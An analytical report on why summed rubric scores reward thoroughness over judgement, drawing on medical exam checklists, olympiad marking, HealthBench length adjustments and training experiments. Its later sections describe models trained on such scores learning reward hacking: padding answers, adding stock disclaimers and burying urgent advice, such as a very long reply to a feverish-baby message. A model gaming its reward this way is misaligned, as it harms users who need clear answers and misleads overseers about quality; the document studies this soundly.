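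By itself, the easiest-item argument implies only that the policy learns the easy items first, and perhaps that a short training run ends before it learns the hard ones. It doesn't imply that the policy gets worse at anything, because once every answer includes the reminder, the policy has nothing more to gain from that item but can still earn points from hard ones.

Answers get worse only if meeting the easy items makes the hard ones less likely to be met. This happens in the ankle example because the additional facts push the recommendation towards the end. A policy that moves from the short answer to the exhaustive one loses three quality points and gains five fact points, so its total score rises by two although the answer is worse.

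### When the tilt disappears

The tilt depends on $E$ being larger than $S$ when a careful reader would prefer the short answer, and there are several reasons $E$ might not be larger.

In the simplest case, the exhaustive answer is also well judged. If it contained all nine facts about the ankle, put the recommendation first and remained easy to act on, it would deserve its score of 12/12, and $S$ would be zero. A capable model can sometimes write such an answer, but this becomes harder as the list of facts grows.

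Another option is to set each category's share before writing any items. Decision analysts call this hierarchical weighting. People first divide the weight among objectives, then divide each objective's weight among its attributes. In an example from Pöyhönen, an objective with a weight of 0.70 has three attributes that take 20%, 30% and 50% of it, or 0.14, 0.21 and 0.35. If the objective had ten attributes instead of three, they would still share 0.70.

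For a rubric, this means that splitting a category into finer items doesn't change the balance between categories, as in the last row of the table. Someone still has to choose what share of the score quality should get. Facts would also remain easier to add than good judgement, so a policy could still add them first.

The advantage also disappears if each added sentence loses, on average, at least as many points as it gains. This requires penalties that continue after the first fault. A rubric with one item against errors and another against wordiness doesn't provide them, because an answer that has already failed both items can grow without losing more points.

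For some tasks, the user wants coverage. A scholar who asks for a survey of a field may be glad of every additional point, so the number of points covered is a reasonable measure of success. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* treats breadth as the goal in ResearchQA. A small model trained on the plain sum scored 62.9 on it, against 61.1 for one trained on a version of the rubric in which items earn credit only as groups. Larger models trained in these two ways scored 65.8 and 64.9, respectively.

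## Do checklists used to grade people show the same fault?

They can, although the evidence is more mixed than many medical educators assume. Since the 1970s, medical schools have tested candidates with the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), a series of short timed stations. At many stations, an actor plays a patient while an examiner uses a checklist to tick off what the candidate asks, does or explains. The checklist is a rubric, and the total of the ticks is a summed score. Examiners often also rate the overall performance, which resembles holistic scoring, so researchers can compare the two.

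### Experienced doctors with fewer points

*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) reports the best-known comparison. The study tested 14 medical students on clinical placements, 14 residents training in family practice and 14 practising family physicians. Each held 15-minute interviews with two actors playing psychiatric patients, and an examiner scored the interviews with a yes-or-no checklist and an overall rating. The practising physicians got better overall ratings than the other two groups but worse checklist scores.

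The usual explanation is that experts need fewer questions. A student interviewing a tearful patient may work through a memorised list of questions about sleep, appetite, alcohol and family history. An experienced physician may recognise depression within minutes and then ask mainly about things that could change the diagnosis or treatment. A checklist with an item for every routine question gives the student more points and gives the physician no credit for knowing which questions to skip.

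In a later study, *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002) coded every utterance in two interviews per person at these three levels. All groups spoke more than once every ten seconds on average. Questions made up 76% of the students' utterances and 67% of the physicians'. At 90 utterances per interview, that would be about 68 questions for a student and 60 for a physician. The difference is in the predicted direction but small, and the only statistically significant difference between the groups was in how they used summary statements. The researchers wanted examiners to give credit for summaries, empathy and information, but concluded that the patterns of expertise were too subtle to capture by counting.

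Students may also do well on checklists because they know better than practising physicians what examiners listen for, since they sit more exams.

*Development and validation of clinical performance assessment in simulated medical emergencies* compares 11 experts with 7 less experienced clinicians item by item. Of the 14 routine items, the experts did better on 7, tied on 4 and did worse on 3. Seven experts asked about the patient's medications, and none of the novices did. But only 5 of the 11 experts took the patient's temperature, compared with 5 of the 7 novices, and only 4 experts examined the skin, compared with 5 novices.

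The researchers dropped those two items from their final rubric. On the published counts, this widens the experts' lead from 10 percentage points (75% against 65%) to 17 (81% against 64%). Some of that gain is circular, because the researchers chose which items to drop by looking at the same performances. The groups were also tiny. The counts still show how a checklist can favour experts overall while a few of its items favour beginners, and enough such items would reverse the ranking.

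In medical education, Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, contrast checklists that cover everything with checklists limited to items that separate competing diagnoses. They report that in earlier research on physical examinations, the more selective checklists gave more generalizable scores. *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations* points out that choosing items is still hard because doctors often disagree about what to include and how much weight to give it. Homer, Fuller and colleagues, in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, describe how some examiners have moved from long lists of yes-or-no items towards key features and larger chunks that can carry different weights.

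### How general is the result?

Wood and Pugh (2019) call the claim that checklists miss expertise a "doctrine" and object that it rests mainly on two psychiatry stations. They examined 27 stations from three rounds of an exam for internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years. At only one station did overall ratings rise with training while checklist scores did not. At 13 stations, both rose equally. This is good evidence that checklists don't generally miss expertise, but weaker evidence against the original result, because Wood and Pugh studied only residents, and Hodges and colleagues found the reversal in practising physicians. The fault may appear only once people are experienced enough to take shortcuts safely.

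Overall ratings have a clearer but limited advantage in tests of surgical skill. Regehr and colleagues (1998) tested 53 surgery residents, with one to six years of training, on eight simulated operations. At each station, one surgeon filled in a checklist and then gave an overall rating, while another gave only an overall rating. Checklist scores alone accounted for 58% of the variation in the residents' level of training, and adding the first surgeon's overall rating raised this to 71%. Filling in the checklist first did not make the overall rating any more reliable or valid. Checklist scores did reflect expertise, but less fully than overall ratings did. The stations tested technique on bench models, so the result provides little evidence about whether residents know which questions to leave out.

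*A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) is the broadest comparison. It covers 45 studies of simulated clinical tasks, with 1,819 trainees. The checklists averaged 19 items and the rating scales six. Both usually separated levels of training about equally well, but where they differed, the rating scale typically did better. Nearly all the tasks were technical, and the reviewers warn that the findings may not apply to other kinds. That warning matters here because a language model's written answer is more like a consultation than a technical task such as tying a surgical knot.

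### Reliability and what it leaves open

Reliability measures how consistent scores are, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. It can refer to agreement between examiners, between the items of one instrument or between stations. The table adds figures from a University of Ottawa thesis, *Comparing scoring instruments for the performance assessment of professional competencies*, which used data from 1,587 candidates in a medical licensing exam.

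| Source | Consistency between | Checklist | Overall rating or rating scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilgen and colleagues, pooled | Examiners | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Ilgen and colleagues, pooled | Items | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Ilgen and colleagues, pooled | Stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Regehr and colleagues | Stations | 0.79 | 0.89 after a checklist, 0.85 alone |
| Ottawa thesis, two patient cases | Items | 0.55 and 0.64 | 0.87 and 0.79 |

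Checklist scores are slightly more consistent than rating-scale scores across examiners, but less consistent across items and stations. Some of the gap across stations arises because each station usually has its own checklist, whereas examiners use the same rating scale throughout. Low consistency between items may also reflect a checklist that covers several different skills, often by design. The pooled estimate for consistency between items, 0.66, comes from only four studies and has a confidence interval from 0 to 0.84.

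The advantage of overall ratings also shrinks in some designs. Cunnington, Neville and Norman (1996), in *The risks of thoroughness*, had examiners score 39 students with detailed checklists and another 57 with a single rating per station. The two formats were equally reliable and correlated about equally with a multiple-choice test. Cunnington and colleagues suggest in their discussion that overall ratings may still be more valid, but these measurements showed no difference.

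A consistent rating can also measure the wrong thing. In the Ottawa thesis, the rating scales were more reliable than the checklists, but scores on the scales correlated most strongly with a separate rating of how the candidate interacted with the patient. Examiners meant to judge clinical skill may have been responding partly to a pleasant manner. Language model judges have a similar bias toward longer answers.

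Ilgen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between checklist scores and overall ratings across the studies they could pool. The same examiner gave both scores in 39 of the 45 studies they reviewed, which probably raised the figure. Results from other studies vary widely. *Agreement and reliability of global rating versus checklist scores* (Ibrahim, McCall and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.92 between the total checklist and overall scores of 36 students in Rwanda, but correlations as low as 0.28 at single stations. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, a study of 144 residents, found a correlation of only 0.19. In that study, overall ratings also correlated weakly but significantly with a knowledge test, while checklist scores did not.

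If the fault came from checklists rewarding routine questions, checklist scores and overall ratings should agree least at stations where candidates take a patient's history. In *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, Khan, Khan and Cho found this pattern in one of two courses for the same 93 students. Checklist scores accounted for 40% and 45% of the variation in overall ratings at that course's two history stations, compared with 74% and 86% at its two management stations. In the other course, a history station had the closest agreement. Different groups of students had different examiners and actors, which could explain some of the inconsistency.

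Compensation is a worry in these exams too. *Development of a dynamic clinical assessment for finals* warns that a candidate can pick up many marks, miss something essential and still pass the station. In the Rwandan exam, six of the 540 station performances failed on overall ratings and none failed on checklists. That would fit the worry, but the lack of checklist failures is surprising. At one station the average was 73% and the standard deviation 11 points, so with a pass mark of 64.4%, several students would be expected to fail.

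### The case for checklists

An examiner who must decide whether a candidate washed their hands has less room for personal taste than one who must rate professionalism. Ilgen and colleagues suggest that checklists may therefore require less examiner training and may give candidates better feedback, but they say both points need further study. They also note that writing a checklist still takes subjective judgement.

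*Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of heart ultrasound, supports using checklists for feedback. Both the checklist and the overall rating separated 45 physicians by expertise, but the checklist was more reliable and could give separate scores for different views and technical aspects. A trainee can't learn from a single overall score which view to practise. This checklist scored items on a five-point scale instead of yes or no, so it may have lost less information than checklists usually do.

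But specific items don't guarantee that examiners will agree. In the emergency care study, the reliability between examiners scoring the same performances with a checklist was only 0.30 for correctness and 0.39 for timeliness. "Gave oxygen" may be easy to judge, but for "gave oxygen in time" the examiner must also decide how quickly the patient needed it.

### Partial credit in mathematics

Mathematics olympiads have had a similar dispute about how to add up points. Evan Chen, a coach who also runs a contest, discusses it in *Against exploitable rubrics* (2024). Each problem is worth 7 points. Under the older marking schemes, a complete solution earned 7, one with a small gap earned 5 or 6, and a great deal of progress earned only 2. If a problem had two parts, solving either might earn 2 points and solving both 7. Newer schemes are often additive, meaning they divide the 7 points among pieces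 of the solution and award each piece's points separately.

Suppose a contestant has time to finish one two-part problem or to do the easier part of three. If the additive scheme pays 3 points for an easier part, the best plan changes:

| Work completed | Older scheme | Additive scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts of one problem | 7 | 7 |
| The easier part of each of three problems | 6 | 9 |

Chen calls a rubric exploitable if knowing it encourages contestants to do something other than solve more problems. He describes contestants who have no real hope of solving a hard problem but work through special cases or search for easy "crumbs". One scheme from 2018 gave a point for proving that $a_i=0$ was impossible, and Chen, as a coach, responded that he would have to tell his students such remarks can earn points.

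His most telling example concerns two students who see that coordinates could in principle solve a geometry problem. Alice judges that the calculation is too long to finish and abandons the approach. Bob starts anyway, writes five pages and gives up. Partial credit for Bob's pages would reward the worse judgement, and coaches would have to teach students to write out calculations they don't expect to finish.

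A decent argument for additive marking is that it is kinder to students who seldom solve a whole problem. Chen accepts some additive marking on the easiest problems for that reason, though he would rather add another easy problem to the exam. He argues from his experience as a marker and doesn't measure whether contestants changed how they spent their time, or whether additive schemes ranked them less accurately.

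### Limited time and cheap text

At one utterance every ten seconds, ten more questions take an exam candidate about 100 seconds, or 11% of a 15-minute interview. A candidate who spends that time on routine questions may never reach the important one, so the time limit restricts how far candidates can raise their scores by being thorough. Extra text takes a language model almost no time, so the human studies probably understate how far a model could raise its score this way.

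The physicians also had no reason to adapt to the checklist, whereas a model in training adapts over thousands of prompts. Chen's argument fits training better than the medical studies do, because he treats marking as a repeated game in which contestants learn from past schemes. He says a contestant who has seen 100 earlier schemes by the same person doesn't need to see the current one. A model usually doesn't see the rubric for its prompt either, but it can learn from its rewards what the rubric writer tends to include.

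High correlations between checklist scores and overall ratings are weaker evidence about models than they appear. Medical studies often mix beginners with advanced trainees, and a much better candidate will tend to do well on any sensible measure. GRPO compares answers from a single policy. These may differ little in competence, so length and thoroughness can have more influence on the ranking.

The success of overall ratings is also hard to transfer to language models. Regehr and colleagues used qualified surgeons as raters, who knew from their own work what a good operation looks like. A language model giving a single overall rating may lack that kind of judgement, so the surgical results don't show whether its rating would be better than a checklist score.

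## How much does a longer answer gain on the same rubric?

On HealthBench, a longer answer gains about 3 points out of 100 for every 500 extra characters, or roughly 80 words of English. This estimate comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a report of test results released with the model. OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings, which control how much they write, and fitted a straight line to the scores. It now uses the slope to adjust each model's score for answer length.

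The adjusted score is

$$S_{\text{adj}}=S-b\,\frac{L-2000}{500},$$

where $S$ is the original score from 0 to 100, $L$ the length of the answer in characters and $b$ the penalty per 500 characters. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, a longer one loses points and a shorter one gains some. The choice of 2,000 doesn't affect rankings. With 3,000 as the neutral length, every HealthBench score would be about 6 points higher.

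OpenAI estimated a separate penalty for each of four versions of the benchmark. HealthBench Hard is a selection of difficult conversations, HealthBench Professional consists of requests from clinicians, and HealthBench Consensus uses only items that physicians agreed were important.

| Benchmark | Penalty per 500 extra characters | Average unadjusted score, five GPT-5 models | Penalty as a share of the points still missing |
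|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 2.99 | 60.4 | 7.6% |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | 37.2 | 6.2% |
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | 51.6 | 3.0% |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | 95.7 | 4.7% |

### Why length hardly matters on Consensus

The Consensus items may cover things that extra text doesn't help with, such as whether the answer includes advice to go to hospital when that's needed. Or the models may have too few points left to gain, since they already score around 95.

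The last column of the table helps separate these explanations. It divides each penalty by the points that the five models still miss on average. On HealthBench, 500 more characters recover 7.6% of the missing points, and on Consensus they recover 4.7%. The penalties differ by a factor of 15, but these shares differ by a factor of only 1.6. Professional has a lower share than Consensus. Most of the flatness therefore seems to come from the high scores.

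This comparison is rough, because the models that OpenAI ran at different verbosity settings may have had different average scores. The last few points on Consensus may also be impossible to earn by writing more. A better test would run a weak model that scores about 60 on Consensus at several verbosity settings. If it still gained only 0.2 points per 500 characters, the items would be the more likely reason for the small gain.

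### How the adjustment reorders the GPT-5 models

OpenAI publishes scores for five models with and without the adjustment. The table shows them for two of the benchmarks.

| Model | HealthBench: mean length | Unadjusted | Adjusted | Professional: mean length | Unadjusted | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 3,616 | 51.0 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 4,863 | 48.0 | 39.6 |
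| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 3,400 | 50.0 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 | 3,308 | 51.9 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 3,818 | 57.2 | 51.8 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest HealthBench score before adjusting for length and the lowest after. The adjustment subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above the neutral length. GPT-5.1's average answer is 2,222 characters above it, so its score drops by 13.3 points. GPT-5 loses 5.4 points and moves into first place.

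Before the adjustment, the five models rank in the same order by HealthBench score as by answer length. This is partly coincidence, because GPT-5.5 beats GPT-5.4 by 2.7 points with answers only 38 characters longer, and that extra length accounts for only about 0.2 points. On Professional, GPT-5.1 writes the longest answers but comes last, and the adjustment doesn't change the order of the five models.

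How much does the reversal depend on the exact penalty? Two models tie when the penalty per 500 characters is

$$b^*=500\,\frac{S_1-S_2}{L_1-L_2}.$$

GPT-5.1 leads GPT-5 by 1.1 points and writes 1,318 more characters, so the two would tie at a penalty of 0.42. OpenAI's estimate of the penalty is seven times that, so GPT-5 would still be ahead after the adjustment even if the estimate were much too high. GPT-5.1 would tie with GPT-5.4 at 2.18, which is much closer to the estimate. GPT-5.1's fall from first place is therefore well supported, but its fall to last place is less certain.

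The top-scoring models on HealthBench Hard show the same pattern. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 score almost the same before the adjustment (41.6 and 41.4) but differ by more than 9 points after it (34.7 and 25.4).

### Newer models with shorter answers

In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for a ChatGPT update, applied the same four penalties to models that mostly write less than 2,000 characters on HealthBench. The adjustment raises these models' scores. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which averages 1,514 characters, goes from 52.1 to 55.0.

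A model can also meet more rubric items with less text. On HealthBench Hard, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 27.1 before any adjustment, against 21.3 for GPT-5.5 Instant, with answers about a fifth shorter. On Professional, it leads by 15.9 points with answers that are 119 characters longer, which accounts for only about 0.35 points of that lead.

The comparison is less clear for GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model. OpenAI states that Luna improved on GPT-5.5 Instant on every evaluation, but on HealthBench this is true only after adjusting for length. Luna scores 50.7 to GPT-5.5 Instant's 50.9 before the adjustment, and 53.3 to 51.4 after it. Any penalty above about 0.3 points per 500 characters would put Luna ahead, so the claim is reasonable.

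Gaps this small can also come from how a developer runs the benchmark. According to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench values on 22 September, 19 days after publishing them, to correct a misconfiguration.

### A second experiment, on laboratory results

Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on Med Evidence Bench. They gave a random third of its open-ended scenarios, 406 in all, to two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. Each model answered every scenario three times, once when asked for an interpretation that was "concise but complete" in substance, once when asked for an interpretation with no mention of length, and once when asked for a detailed interpretation. The scenarios, rubrics and other settings stayed the same.

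From the concise to the detailed request, the median answer grew from about 506 to 1,905 characters for DeepSeek and from 824 to 2,519 for Qwen. The score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose with length in both models:

| Model | Scenarios | Gain per 1,000 characters | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Standardized | 0.079 | 0.056 to 0.104 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Standardized | 0.042 | 0.024 to 0.060 |
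| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Real-world | 0.052 | 0.033 to 0.071 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Real-world | 0.057 | 0.033 to 0.083 |

The average of the four is 0.058. At these rates, asking for a detailed answer instead of a concise one raises either model's score by roughly 0.08 to 0.09, which is a quarter or more of its overall score on the open-ended scenarios (0.31 for DeepSeek and 0.34 for Qwen).

On OpenAI's scale, 0.058 per 1,000 characters would be 2.9 points per 500, almost the same as the HealthBench penalty, but the match is a coincidence. The answers in this experiment are in Chinese, where one character is often a whole word, so 500 characters hold much more content than 500 English letters.

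The physicians who wrote the rubrics for Med Evidence Bench were not allowed to score the same medical claim twice within a scenario. When one item caused or included another, they had to merge the two or split them further so that a judge could decide on each separately. If they followed these rules consistently, the gain from longer answers on this benchmark didn't come from counting one claim twice. Overlapping items may add to the gain on other benchmarks.

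The other rule gives a zero to any answer with a safety-critical error. Longer answers have more chances to include such an error, and the measured gain already accounts for that risk. The gain was still positive in all four cases, probably because the listed errors were rare.

### When an adjustment changes a ranking

Zhao and colleagues used the average gain to adjust the scores of all ten models they tested. The ranking on the real-world scenarios didn't change. On the standardized scenarios, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, which wrote the longest answers, fell from second place to fourth, and Kimi-K3 rose from fourth to second. A few models further down also changed places, but the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.93.

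Length clearly affected scores here too, but the ranking changed little because the ten models' scores are far apart. On the standardized scenarios, they range from 0.29 to 0.66, a spread of 0.37. The difference between the longest and shortest average answers is worth only about 0.09. By contrast, the scores of the five GPT-5 models on HealthBench are at most 8.5 points apart, and the difference in length is worth up to 11.6 points.

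Length is therefore most likely to decide a ranking when the models are close in ability but write very different amounts, as is often the case with successive versions from one developer. The ranking on Med Evidence Bench was stable, but length still affected the scores, and Doubao's standardized score fell from 0.453 to 0.407.

### Problems with a straight line

Using a single slope means assuming that every 500 characters add the same number of points, which can't be true over the whole range. GPT-5.5 Instant scores 50.9 on HealthBench with answers of 1,922 characters. An answer with no text would score close to nothing, so the first 1,922 characters add an average of about 13 points per 500, more than four times OpenAI's penalty. The gain must become much smaller by around 2,000 characters, and it may keep shrinking after that.

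The gain from extra length may level off. GPT-5's answers are 629 characters longer than GPT-5.4's and score 7.4 points higher, while GPT-5.1's answers are 1,318 characters longer than GPT-5's and score only 1.1 points higher. This is weak evidence because the models differ in other ways. But if the gain does level off at around 3,000 characters, the straight-line adjustment for length subtracts too many points from GPT-5.1's score.

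It would also score very short answers too low. Under OpenAI's formula, a 500-character answer gets a bonus of 9 points on HealthBench. If cutting an answer from 2,000 characters to 500 loses 20 or 30 points in missed items, the bonus makes up for less than half of that. The adjusted score would then favour medium-length answers, even for a reader who wanted two sentences.

The experiment on Med Evidence Bench can't settle the shape of the curve, because three requests per model give only three points to fit.

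Models also differ in how much they gain from longer answers. On the standardized scenarios, DeepSeek gained almost twice as much per character as Qwen, though the confidence intervals overlap slightly. A single average slope therefore adjusts DeepSeek's scores too little on those scenarios and Qwen's too much. Zhao and colleagues present their adjusted scores as a sensitivity analysis because they estimated the slope from two models and applied it to ten.

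The same concern applies when OpenAI compares its models with those of other companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reproduces a chart of HealthBench Professional scores, with GPT-5.4 at 48.1, Claude Opus 4.7 at 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 43.8 and physicians' written answers at 43.7. The scores for GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 match the length-adjusted ones in the system card, so OpenAI probably adjusted the other scores in the same way, using a slope it had estimated from its own models.

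If Claude's answers averaged 4,000 characters, the adjustment would take 5.9 points from its score. If Claude gained only half as much from length as OpenAI's models do, that would be 2.9 points too many, and the correct adjustment would put it ahead of GPT-5.4. The physicians' score has the same weakness, because a doctor who writes less leaves out different things than a model on a lower verbosity setting does, and may leave out exactly what the patient didn't need.

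### Is the extra text worth reading?

A request for detail changes what an answer contains as well as how long it is. A model asked for a detailed interpretation of a laboratory report may add a calculation it would otherwise have skipped, which a clinician might find useful. The slopes combine the gain from such additions with the gain from routine warnings and background. OpenAI accepts that longer answers may be better when the added information is valuable, but its adjustment removes the whole average gain from length.

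The full adjustment is therefore right only if the extra text is worth nothing to the reader, and the unadjusted score is right only if the text deserves every point it earns. Let $f$ be the share of the gain that is deserved. A fair score is then

$$S-(1-f)\,b\,\frac{L-2000}{500}.$$

With OpenAI's penalty for HealthBench, GPT-5.1 stays first only if $f$ is above 86% and comes last only if $f$ is below 27%. An $f$ above 86% seems unlikely for answers that average 4,222 characters and are often written for members of the public. But an $f$ of a third or a half is quite plausible and would put GPT-5.1 in the middle, so the adjusted score probably makes it look worse than it is.

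To estimate $f$, someone would have to show readers the short and long versions of the same answers and ask which they would rather have received. A clinician checking a drug interaction would probably choose differently from a parent whose baby has a fever.

Longer answers can also be more likely to contain an error, which the rubric misses. In conversations where users had reported factual errors, OpenAI found that the individual claims of GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims per answer, so its answers were only 3% less likely to contain an error, a small improvement for readers who need the whole answer to be right.

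## What does a model learn when it is trained on a summed rubric score?

In medicine, small models learn to write answers several times as long as before. These answers meet more rubric items, but judges that don't see the rubric usually prefer the untrained model's answers. Results are more mixed in science and dialogue, and the training clearly helps on writing tasks. Most of the evidence comes from Mahmoud and colleagues and from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

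### The same judges with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical prompts using rubrics from RubricHub, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. This judge was fairly accurate, agreeing on 92% of items with the majority of three frontier models that took no part in the training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). After training, the three frontier models compared the trained and untrained models' answers to 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without it. Without the rubric (rubric-free judging), they rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and gave it an overall rating.

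The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. Of the 432 prompts where both comparisons had a clear winner, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it on 304, while the opposite happened on only 8.

| Rubric-free rating (1 to 7) | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
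| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The trained model improved only on completeness, the quality closest to what its rubrics measured.

Under the instructions for rubric-free judging, judges had to count false claims and score an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. Most readers would probably agree with that rule, but it builds part of the expected result into the test.

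### Which items the trained model meets

The same categories that describe what RubricHub's items check also show where the model improved. The percentages here weight each item by its points.

| Category | Met by untrained model | Met by trained model | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety disclaimer | 25.6% | 60.4% | +34.9 |
| Topic mention | 35.0% | 58.4% | +23.4 |
| List of entities | 28.0% | 46.1% | +18.1 |
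| Specific assertion | 21.1% | 33.7% | +12.5 |
| Style and communication | 54.2% | 59.9% | +5.7 |
| **All presence items** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** | **+14.9** |
| Verified correctness | 36.2% | 39.1% | +2.9 |
| Constraint | 59.4% | 53.0% | −6.3 |
| **All absence items** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** | **−2.0** |

Disclaimers improved the most. They account for about a fifth of the total gain but only 8.4% of the weight. A model can add one, such as advice to consult a doctor, without knowing anything about the case. The judges' safety rating fell slightly, so the extra disclaimers don't seem to have made the answers safer.

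Specific assertions improved the least of the factual items, which fits the argument that training favours easy points. But they carry half the weight, so they still supplied almost half of the total gain. The model clearly learned more than stock phrases. It's less clear whether the model got better at choosing the facts that matter, because a much longer answer has more chances to include any given fact.

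Oddly, verified correctness rose slightly while the rating for factual correctness fell. Judges may look for errors less carefully when they give a single verdict on an item than when they are instructed to count false claims.

### More text and more claims

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, or from roughly 330 words to 920. The number of factual claims also rose, as did the number of incorrect ones. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at eight points in training to see whether these changes go together. Pooling all the prompts would have hidden the relationship, because hard prompts tend to produce answers that meet fewer items and contain more errors.

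Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence items tended to be longer (correlation 0.53). They also tended to contain more claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the proportion of claims that were incorrect hardly changed (−0.01). Absence items had no correlation with length.

These correlations suggest that the trained model makes more mistakes mainly because it makes more claims. The rating scale for factual correctness counts errors, with a 5 for one or two wrong claims and a 3 for three or four. An answer with three times as many claims and the same error rate would therefore get a lower rating. The lower rating is reasonable because each false claim can mislead a reader, but it doesn't show that the model lost medical knowledge.

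On HealthBench, the trained model's answers grew less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, and its score rose from 21.2 to 30.8. At the rate OpenAI estimated for its own models, that much extra text would add about 8.2 points, most of the 9.6-point gain. OpenAI's models are far stronger than this one, so the rate may not apply to it, but medical quality could have improved much less than the score did.

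The judges also disagreed less on HealthBench. On 718 prompts with a clear winner in both comparisons, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model 68% of the time, and judges without it preferred the untrained model 57% of the time. The overall rating fell by only 0.24.

Mahmoud and colleagues link these smaller effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. That balance could explain the preferences of judges who used the rubrics, but not the rubric-free ratings, because the model's training was the same in both cases. A simpler explanation is that the answers' length increased less, so their conciseness scores fell less (1.38 points instead of 2.91).

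### A large fall on physicians' items

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measures the effects of medical training with two scores. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics, and appropriateness is the score on the physician-consensus items, which the researchers kept out of training. They trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps, with 64 prompts per step, and averaged three runs. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. Appropriateness fell even further for the 8B version, from 62.5 to 29.5.

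To the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters, or more than 1,700 words. It failed both physician items for that conversation. One is against wordy emergency advice. The other requires the answer to ask for the information that decides whether the baby needs emergency care, or to give advice for each likely situation, and the reply did neither despite its length. In a different conversation, the trained model wrote 2,165 characters before telling the user to call 911.

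The researchers repeated the training and saved the model every 50 steps. On a sample of 300 prompts, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and reached 23.8 by step 300, so more than 60% of the drop happened in the first sixth of training. A developer would have had to stop training very early to avoid it, and might have seen no reason to do so from the coverage score alone.

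The size of the fall depends heavily on which model does the judging:

| Judge | Appropriateness, untrained | Appropriateness, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.7 | 14.4 |

Doubao-lite belongs to the same family as the training judge, so it may miss some of the same faults. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the source of the main figures, is more credible. On answers graded by physicians, its agreement with them was 0.62, where 1 is perfect, and the average physician's was 0.65. But on items about complex responses, its agreement was only 0.45, compared with 0.57 for physicians. The graded answers also didn't come from the trained model, so DeepSeek may be less reliable on the trained model's 11,700-character answers. All three judges show a change in the same direction, but its size is uncertain.

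### Differences between domains

The researchers also trained separate models for science, dialogue and writing. They then had a judge compare about 300 pairs of answers per domain without a rubric, showing it each pair in both orders. The table counts a preference only when the judge chose the same answer both times.

| Domain | DeepSeek: untrained / no clear winner / trained | Luna: untrained / no clear winner / trained |
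|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 136 / 93 / 71 | 229 / 55 / 16 |
| Science | 3 / 35 / 262 | 151 / 134 / 15 |
| Dialogue | 45 / 117 / 138 | 81 / 114 / 99 |
| Writing | 0 / 8 / 292 | 4 / 30 / 266 |

In writing, both judges overwhelmingly preferred the trained model, but in science they had opposite preferences. DeepSeek preferred the more complete answer overall, while Luna usually didn't. DeepSeek detected the padding there too. When it judged separately whether an answer kept to helpful material and avoided repetition, the trained model's preferred answers passed at most 1% of the time, compared with 35% to 42% for the untrained model's answers.

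That question about padding is one of four that the researchers used in every domain. The other three are whether the answer addresses the main request first, adapts to the user's situation, and separates well-supported claims from uncertain ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses the name "appropriateness" both for the score on these four questions and for a different score on physicians' items.

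The researchers edited the untrained model's answers, which helps to compare the domains. In one edit they named something from the rubric without explaining it, and in another they added relevant material that no item required. The table compares each edit's effect on the reward, in points out of 100, with the later change in the four-question score.

| Domain | Reward for naming an item | Reward for extra material | Change in four-question score after training |
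|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 |

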